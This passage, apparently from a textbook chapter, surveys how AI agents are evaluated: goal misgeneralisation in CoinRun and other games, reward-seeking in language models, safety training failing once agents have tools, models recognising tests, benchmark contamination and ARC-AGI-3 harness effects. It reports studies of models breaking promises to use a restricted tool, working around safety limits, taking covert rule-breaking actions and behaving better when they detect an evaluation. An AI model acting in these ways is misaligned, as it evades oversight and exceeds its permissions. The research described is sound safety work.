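An average can also hide where an agent fails. Suppose two delivery robots each succeed in 90 per cent of trials across 100 buildings. The first succeeds 90 per cent of the time in every building, while the second always succeeds in 90 buildings and always fails in the other ten. The success rate in each robot's worst ten buildings is therefore 90 per cent for the first and zero for the second.

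Rutherford and colleagues found that several training methods gave a simulated robot similar average success across all sampled levels, but that the method favouring levels of intermediate difficulty did better on the hardest ones.

They replay the worst levels before scoring them, and an example from Gilewicz and colleagues shows how large the error would otherwise be. Suppose there are 2,000 levels on which an agent's true success rate is always 0.5. If it plays each level four times, it will fail all four attempts on about 125 levels and succeed once on about 500. The worst quarter therefore consists of 125 levels with a score of 0 and 375 with a score of 0.25:

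apparent worst-quarter score = (125 × 0 + 375 × 0.25) / 500 ≈ 0.19

The true figure is 0.5, since all the levels are equally hard. To avoid this error, Gilewicz and colleagues play every level in two separate rounds, use one round to find the worst quarter of levels and the other to score them, then swap the rounds. The tester should also remove impossible levels, as Rutherford and colleagues do, or the worst-case score may be zero for every agent.

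For a comparison of learning algorithms in a game, the average and its interval are usually enough. The worst case should also be reported when one agent will serve many different places or people, or when a failure could cause harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which deals mainly with language-model agents, likewise separates the severity of failures from how consistently an agent behaves when it repeats a task. It cites an industrial safety standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. A run of 1,000 test episodes without a dangerous failure would establish, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 330. Showing that an agent meets the standard with the same confidence would take about 300,000 independent episodes without a dangerous failure.

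## Checking which goal the agent learned

A held-out score can be accurate without showing which goal the agent learned. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent that learned to go right can score well on new levels, just like one that learned to reach the coin.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from the effects of a badly written reward. CoinRun's reward is correct, since only the coin earns points. The problem is the training levels, where going right always leads to the coin.

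### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, with the coin in its usual place by the end wall. That is several times as many levels as Cobbe and colleagues' agents needed to handle new ones. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

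A low reward would not have shown this by itself, because an agent that dies at the first monster earns nothing either. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted two outcomes separately:

- In a failure of skill, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. They measured this on levels like the training ones.
- In a failure of goal, the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. They measured this on levels with a randomly placed coin.

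Another series of agents trained with the coin at a random spot in some of the levels. Agents pursued the wrong goal much less often when the coin was moved in only 2 per cent of training levels, and less often still when it was moved in more of them.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent also ran to the end when trained only on the standard levels. They then varied the training levels so that the coin was not always at the end wall but could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent. With this change, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, including the other 80 per cent, where it had never seen one.

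An agent that "runs to the end" may have learned to go right, or to go to the wall where the coin used to be. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. But PPO's critic, which predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and its predictions did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The agent's policy and critic had therefore learned different wrong goals, which moving the coin alone could not have shown.

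### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Counting outcomes works in CoinRun because the end of the level is an obvious alternative destination. For other cases, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of the path an agent took:

probability if the agent seeks a goal = sum over possible goals of (prior probability of the goal × probability of this path for an agent seeking it)

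probability if the agent follows reflexes = sum over fixed rules of reaction (prior probability of the rule × probability that it produces this path)

An agent counts as pursuing a wrong goal if it earns little reward but its behaviour is more likely to have come from a goal-seeker than from a system without a goal. Langosco and colleagues tested this method on scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-seeker had produced the paths leading to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that moved at random until they reached a memorised route. The method needs a list of possible goals, and they concede that the calculation soon becomes unworkable in larger environments.

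Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training would be enough. They illustrate the difference between lacking skill and having the wrong goal with an agent that must visit coloured spheres in a particular order and has learned to follow a partner that knows the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following that partner and incurring penalties, although it could observe them. It scored far worse than an agent acting at random, so a competent agent with a wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

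### What an agent scores by ignoring the coin

An agent that only runs right will hit many coins by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent in the same way, and it got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A script that ignored the screen and switched at random between running right, jumping right and moving right and down got the coin in 55.50 per cent, so the agent's score is little evidence that it had half learned the intended goal.

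With so many levels, the difference of 3.63 points is too large to be due to chance. The coin may attract the agent slightly, or the agent may survive longer than the script and so run into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues favour the second explanation and show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. Their baseline can't settle the question, because the script lacks both the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and any attraction to the coin.

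The other two teams used an invisible coin as their baseline. Hiding the coin doesn't affect the agent's skill, so any difference in results must come from seeing the coin. Shah and colleagues' agent earned almost the same reward with the coin visible and invisible, so practically all its successes were accidental. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behaviour.

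Suppose an agent gets 60 coins in 100 levels, or 58 when the coins are invisible, while a simple script gets 55. Of the five coins the agent gets beyond the script's total, three come from skill and two from seeing the coins. Only those two are evidence that it learned anything about the intended goal.

The published rates are not directly comparable. Armstrong and colleagues note that their figure differs considerably from the earlier one, and that one of Langosco's co-authors confirmed the earlier study had used a different baseline. All three teams agree that the standard agent mostly ran right, and the dispute is over how much the coin influenced it.

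### Other cues that can replace the goal

Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in three more games. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent still headed for that corner after they moved the cheese. Varying the cheese's position a little during training helped less than the same approach had in CoinRun. The agent kept relying on location until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

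In a second maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training reward is compatible with both "find yellow things" and "find lines", so either choice is a mistake only if the designer intended the other goal.

In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward for opening chests and uses up a key on each. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so it needed every key. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The agent had learned to value collecting keys, which was only a step towards the goal of opening chests.

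Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, systematically tested which cues agents follow. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, some in one stage and others in two stages with different targets. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, if either.

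A single score per object for each agent correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem, so a tester can't assume that one kind of cue always has more influence. Agents were also still drawn to features of the first target after the second stage of training, even when the second target lacked them, so a tester who looks only at the last stage can miss a cue that still guides the agent's choices.

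### How to separate the goal from its cues

These experiments suggest a procedure:

1. List everything that coincides with the goal in training, such as its place, colour and shape, the steps that lead to it, and the behaviour of other agents. Include the earlier stages of training.
2. Build test levels that separate one of these cues from the goal and leave everything else as it was.
3. Record where the agent goes instead, counting arrivals at the goal, arrivals at the cue and failures to reach either.
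4. Hide the goal from the agent on the same levels to see how often it succeeds by accident.
5. Check its skill on levels like the training ones.

The third step is the one that ordinary benchmarks leave out, because they record only the return.

The procedure's main limit is that the tester must think of the cue. "Go right" is easy to guess in CoinRun, but few people would have guessed that Sonic agents relied on the on-screen timer. Shah and colleagues point out that many features never vary in training. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the pandemic, when nobody building its training data would have thought to include one. The assistant learned to book restaurant tables, and it keeps doing so during the pandemic, when its user would rather meet by video.

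Sometimes a tester can find the cue by reading the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy is a decision tree, in a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Before running any test, a tester could see from the tree that the agent had learned a solution for that one arrangement. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck, which under Langosco and colleagues' definitions is closer to a failure of skill than to learning the wrong goal. The large networks in most game agents are much harder to read than a decision tree.

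### Choosing training levels that expose a wrong goal

The 2 per cent that was so effective in CoinRun is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare levels can fail to correct an agent. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the wrong goal leads to different behaviour from the right one in only a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly can lose at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others:

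average return lost by pursuing the wrong goal ≤ α

If α is 0.001, the agent's average is within 0.001 of the best possible. Training rarely gets any policy that close to optimal, so it is unlikely to replace this one.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the shortfall from the best possible return that PAIRED also uses. An agent with a wrong goal has high regret on the levels that expose it, so it trains on those levels more often. In one of their mazes, where cheese usually lies in a corner, agents trained on randomly sampled levels needed the cheese to be elsewhere in about 10 per cent of them to learn the right goal. With every regret-based method they tried, 1 per cent was enough. The strongest method also edited levels and was given the best possible return on each. It worked in all three test environments at every non-zero share of such levels they tried, down to 1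 in 100,000.

That method used the true best possible return, which practical methods have to estimate. A version that estimated it from the agent's own best result did worse than random sampling in a game like Keys and Chests, where the agent seldom achieved a high return on the levels that mattered. Regret also can't select a level that never appears, so when no training level separated the two goals, the method succeeded only if its edits could create one. Selecting levels by regret removes the need to know which levels are informative, but someone must still supply a generator that can make them and a reward that is correct on them.

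Other methods try to resolve the ambiguity after the original training. Armstrong and colleagues' method collected images from 50 levels with moved coins, without any rewards, and produced two guesses about what the reward was for. After a person picked the right guess, the agent trained further on levels with moved coins and then got the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of both guesses got it in 65.42 per cent. The method is proprietary, and the test was not zero-shot because the agent had extra training. Armstrong and colleagues don't report what an agent trained with the true reward on moved coins would score, so it is hard to say how much of the problem the method solved.

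In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help always improved its performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, it asked only after it had made mistakes. Trinh and colleagues suggest that its internal state may not represent the coin at all, in which case moving the coin would not prompt it to ask.

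### Separating the grader from the developer

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, usually with an automated grader that scores the model's answers. The grader normally rewards what the developer wants during training, just as the coin in CoinRun's training levels is at the right-hand end. A model that learned to satisfy the grader would therefore look the same during training as one that learned to do what the developer wants.

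Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two:

1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents, according to which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks.
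4. They compared how often each copy behaved in a given way.

A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines the measure:

grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader supposedly rewards it and the other party opposes it − rate when the preferences are reversed

In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then can't finish the work without it. The team tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often these versions broke the promise.

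| Version of o3 | Grader supposedly rewards finishing | Grader supposedly rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word. For the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, probably because both drew attention to honesty. Comparing two copies accounts for such side effects.

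Two checks support the measure. On coding tasks, the gap between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little during training, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The team also trained models to please a particular party, and on short programming tasks the measure correctly identified that party each time.

The results don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and they may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

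Where the problem does occur, more varied training may not fix it. Moving the coin in a few levels taught the CoinRun agent that going right doesn't always earn the reward. But a model that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward in every training environment, because the grader decides the reward in all of them. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a simple mathematical model, even suggests that diverse training makes this strategy more likely to emerge. That is still a hypothesis, but it means the standard remedy for a wrong goal needs to be tested on this problem before anyone relies on it.

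### Safety training that doesn't carry over to actions

Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, and much of the testing takes place in conversation. There, a model that has learned to avoid harmful wording may give the same answers as one that has learned to avoid causing harm. The two behave differently once they can act, for example by running programs or editing files.

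*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models with and without tools. Some models that followed the rules when responding only in text broke them once they had tools, and some worked out multi-step ways around the limits. Because the prompts and rules were identical in both conditions, the comparison is good evidence that access to tools caused the change.

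An agent that refuses everything is safe but useless, so *AgentBoundary* (2026) uses 2,787 families of related tasks to check both whether agents finish authorised work and whether they block hidden harm. No system it tested was consistently good at both. The paper concludes that agents must judge what an action will do, not just how a request looks, which is the same distinction as between the coin and the end of the level.

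*ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut which found that the effects of safety training persisted after models were later trained to be helpful. The trade-off between safety and helpfulness, however, worked differently in agent tasks than in chat.

Protection learned from one set of actions can carry over, at least in part, to others. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defences using the same 55 file-system tasks, then tested them without further adaptation in eight other settings, including GitLab, Reddit and an online shop. Without a defence, 41.0 to 63.4 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. One of the defences, MAGE, lowered this range to 15.9 to 33.6 per cent.

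### Models that recognise a test

A language model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested. If it behaves well only when a situation looks like a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Testers can't easily separate the effect of these signs from that of other cues, because any test may contain them.

Models can often distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal signals of each of six models. The classifiers separated the two kinds of prompt with a score above 0.7 in every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models' internal signals contain the information, but not that the models act on it.

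Interventions provide stronger evidence. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study with Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for hidden misbehaviour. The researchers altered the reasoning that models write before acting and measured how often the models took covert actions, meaning rule-breaking hidden from their overseers. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce covert actions, and removing it could increase them. If such a model recognises a test, the test will therefore underestimate how often it misbehaves.

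The effect varies between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites later work by Knecht and colleagues, in which adding or removing such remarks changed the answers of openly available reasoning models only slightly, if at all. Whether a model mentions a test does not reliably show whether the test is affecting its behaviour.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. Partly to avoid such recognition, Højmark and colleagues used training documents to introduce the false beliefs in their tests. When they stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead, some models identified this as a trap and sided with the user.

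Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try adjusting its internal signals so that it behaves during a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues did this successfully with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test.

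## Testing language-model agents in unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

A CoinRun agent has played only the levels its trainers gave it, so testers know that any other level is new to it. They cannot be sure what is new to a language model, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text, code and practice tasks, and its developer usually keeps most of the details secret. People outside the company cannot separate the tasks the model trained on from those it did not, so they cannot calculate a generalisation gap. Testers instead write new tasks and keep them private.

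### Contamination and private test sets

Contamination means that test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. A well-known case is SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the benchmark as 500 real software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. The original fixes are public because the projects are public.

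OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated. Scores had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so OpenAI examined the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of those, or about 82 of the 500 tasks, had tests that rejected working solutions. Such tests make contamination worse, because a model that has memorised the published fix should pass them, while a model that works out its own correct fix may fail.

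OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were also broken.

Keeping tasks private prevents models from learning the answers on the web, but it doesn't help much if the private tasks closely resemble public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, had this problem with its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Both consist of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports leading scores only on non-public tasks.

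*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third benchmark, explains how a developer could get round this. The developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the answers automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process millions of times. The private puzzles are then like new levels from a generator the model has already trained on extensively.

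The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as plain numbers with no mention of ARC, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which matches the colour code in ARC puzzles. This is good evidence that the training data contained ARC puzzles. It doesn't show that Google trained on imitations, because the model could have learned the code from the public puzzles alone.

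### Games without instructions

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games that human designers made by hand, in three sets:

- Anyone can play the 25 public games, which serve only as a demonstration.
- The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models. Their content has to pass through the developers' servers, so there is a small risk of a leak.
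- It keeps another 55 fully private games for a competition and shares them with very few partners.

The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so an agent that has mastered the public games still faces new kinds of levels.

Each game has several levels and takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. On each turn, the player presses a key, selects a cell or undoes the last action. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't matter. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public game in which black pieces move together with their mirror images, and the player has to discover that the aim is to cover all the yellow targets. The third level adds a mirror line that the player can move.

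The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless, apart from basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The games therefore contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The team also tested whether one program could solve two games while being at most half the combined length of a separate program for each. If so, the games were probably too similar. Random play should solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, except for the easy first levels.

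The test is zero-shot, although the model can adapt as it plays. Every exploratory action counts against the model, so the scoring rewards fast learning, as the practice budget does in the Sonic benchmark.

### Scoring actions against a human baseline

To calibrate the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game once, with about 20 minutes to finish. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

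If *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the agent used, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that doesn't complete a level scores 0 for it. Later levels count for more:

game score = sum of (level number × level score) / sum of level numbers

A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so very efficient play on early levels can't make up for failing later ones. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

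Take a game with five levels, so that the level numbers add up to 15. Suppose people need 10, 20 and 30 actions for the first three levels. An agent completes them in 10, 40 and 60 actions and then gets stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0:

game score = (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 0.15

The agent has completed 6/15 of the game by weight, which caps its score at 40 per cent. It scores 15 per cent, so the cap has no effect. An agent that completed all five levels with twice as many actions as people would score 25 per cent. One that matched people on the first two levels and completed no others would score 20 per cent. The last two agents have similar scores but very different weaknesses, so the score is much easier to interpret alongside the number of levels completed.

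To save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human baseline on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because completing a level that slowly would earn less than 4 per cent of its credit. But an agent has to complete each level to reach the next, so stopping it also removes its chance to do better on later levels, which carry more weight. When Han and colleagues relaxed the limits on actions and time for one model on the public games, its score rose from 47.32 to 51.66 per cent, a modest but not negligible increase.

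In its launch announcement, the foundation reported that humans score 100 per cent and leading AI systems 0.26 per cent (ARC Prize, 2026). A forum user, momom2, called this comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measure to get a striking result. A human score of 100 per cent was guaranteed, because the benchmark includes only games that people could complete and the baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level.

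The objection is right about the human score, since 100 per cent clearly represents a competent player rather than a typical one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, which are the easier ones, although OpenAI had an interest in a low figure.

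However, the scoring alone doesn't explain the low AI scores. Because the foundation stops slow agents, any completed level earns at least 4 per cent of its credit. An agent that completed every level as slowly as the rules allow would score 4 per cent overall, so one that scores 0.5 per cent can have completed at most an eighth of the levels by weight.

### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent in eight months

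At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest of the four scores in the paper, 0.50 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

The foundation studied 160 recordings of those two models. The models usually identified what an action did but failed to work out how it helped them win. They also mistook unfamiliar games for games from their training data, such as Tetris, Pong and CoinRun, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply.

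Completing a level did not prove that a model understood the game, either. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character, because the level could be completed despite that error. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but the model kept the same assumption and never recovered.

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a new record of only about 1.5 per cent. The table shows some later results on the semi-private games, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*, with the two figures for GPT-6 Astra taken from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

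| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own harness features | 99.9% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
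| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The results page doesn't list the harness used for each score. Its only score for GPT-6, 99.95 per cent, matches the one obtained with OpenAI's own features, so the scores from September onwards may not be comparable with those from July.

Scores have improved under either harness, but not for every model. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3 and 2.82 per cent. Evidently, a model that can work out a rule from fixed examples, as in ARC-AGI-2, can't always find one by experiment, as ARC-AGI-3 requires.

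With OpenAI's features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected an AI able to complete a game to need much more exploration than a person. Instead, it found that once leading models have inferred how a game works, they generally need about as many actions as people do. In the recordings, Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, listing the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its planned moves in order.

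### How much of the score comes from the harness

In July, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and found two causes in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

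OpenAI then ran the model with two settings from its own products. The first kept the model's reasoning between turns, and the second, called compaction, summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue" but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

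The foundation therefore tested GPT-6 Astra in two ways. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's features to retain reasoning and compact long conversations. The table shows scores on the semi-private games for four of the six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
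|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. TNW also criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because only Sol's score comes from the standard harness. When both models use the standard harness, the increase is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

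Which of Astra's scores is more useful depends on the comparison. The adapter is fairer for comparing the model with people, because the people who set the baseline could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The standard harness makes it easier to compare models, but it partly measures how well a model writes notes for itself, and it disadvantages a model trained to rely on retained reasoning. The adapter score is more relevant to someone who wants to use the model, since customers can turn on the same features.

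Han and colleagues measured the effect of the harness in more detail by testing GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with a series of harnesses, each adding capabilities to the one before.

| Change to the harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with each screen as a grid of numbers | 13.33% |
| Images instead of numbers | 47.32% |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66% |
| Continuous conversation with compaction | 65.82% |
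| Two files for notes, with advice on using them | 70.05% |
| A store of all past images, which the model can re-examine | 94.10% |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.00% |

How much each change helps depends on what the harness already had. Switching to images added 34 points at the start, but when Han and colleagues put number grids back into the complete harness, the model did about as well as with images. One reason may be that images let the model keep a much longer history in a harness that deletes old messages. A grid takes up roughly 4,000 tokens, the units in which a model processes text, and an image about 300.

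A harness can also overfit, because anyone designing one can study the public games. The foundation has released a harness that scores 100 per cent on all of them by replaying human moves, much as the Brute replayed button presses on Atari. A harness that researchers at Duke University built with three public games in mind is a subtler example. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game, but on another the model scored 0 with and without it.

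Han and colleagues' scores come only from public games, so they may partly reflect design choices that suit those games. But the harness also helped on other benchmarks. On 34 browser games from one of these benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the baseline for novice human players.

### Is the difficulty in seeing or in discovering the rules?

The foundation intended ARC-AGI-3 to test reasoning, not perception. It cites the Duke result as evidence that perception was not what limited models, because Opus 4.6 succeeded with the same number grids once it had the right harness. The design of the Duke harness weakens this argument, because it let the model write programs to extract information from its past observations, and a program that finds the objects in a grid handles part of the perception.

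Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026), in *DiG-bench*, rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games so that each screen was a short string of text, keeping the logic as close to the original as they could. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 per cent on the semi-private games at launch, completed every level of all five. It used 29 steps per level on average, compared with 47 for people, although the medians were nearly equal at 24 and 23.

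This suggests that extracting shapes and positions from a grid was a substantial part of the difficulty, but doesn't show how large. Battleday and colleagues say they could not copy the logic exactly, because some puzzles are inherently spatial. They also chose public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones, and pooled runs from two harnesses. Their basic harness retained the model's reasoning between turns, which could account for some of the improvement. Running the original and rewritten games in the same harness would be a cleaner test.

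The five rewritten games were a side experiment. DiG-bench itself has 70 new text games with hidden rules and goals, 49 of them private. In one game, the player must discover that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them. Many games have a "creative mode" in which the player can experiment freely, and extra steps within the limit don't lower the score, because useful experiments often lead away from the goal.

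At least one person beat each game on the first attempt, though some took more than an hour. Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. When Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini a short description of each game's rules, but no strategy advice, it won 69. This control shows that Gemini could read the screen and plan its moves well enough to win almost every game, so its main weakness in the 51 additional games must have been discovering the rules.

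ARC-AGI-3 therefore seems to have combined at least three difficulties for the models of early 2026: interpreting the grid, remembering what they had learned, and finding the rules. A better harness can reduce the first two without improving a model's ability to find the rules.

### What a score near 100 per cent establishes

In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced that its model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation called the result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its reason was that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. They are small, they respond to the same action in the same way every time, and each has a fixed goal.

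Memorising the public games can't explain the result, because Astra achieved it on different, mostly unfamiliar ones. Training on similar games is harder to rule out. The foundation had warned in its paper that a developer could train a model on many synthetic imitations. Battleday and colleagues speculate that leading models now train in so many interactive environments that many short games fall within the range of that training. Learning a new game would then be closer to interpolation than to adapting to something new.

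Neither paper shows that this happened with any particular model. Wide experience of games would also be a good way to get better at learning new ones, as it probably is for people. But if a model learns quickly only in worlds that resemble its training environments, success in short grid games is weak evidence of how it would perform in an unfamiliar office or laboratory. Outsiders can't tell from the scores whether a model has this limitation, because they don't know its training environments. Finding out requires experiments in which researchers choose those environments themselves.

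Some critics object to how companies select the results they publish. TNW reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. But Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI says scores often change just before a launch simply because the model and its harness are still changing. He suggests that companies explain any revision to a published figure.

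Choosing the best effort setting made little difference to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, since all six adapter scores lie between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent. The choice of harness changed the score by 37 points, and the foundation published both scores. Five AI labs sponsor the foundation's work on ARC-AGI-3, so it depends partly on money from the companies it tests. ARC Prize says it has appointed an independent academic panel to audit its testing.

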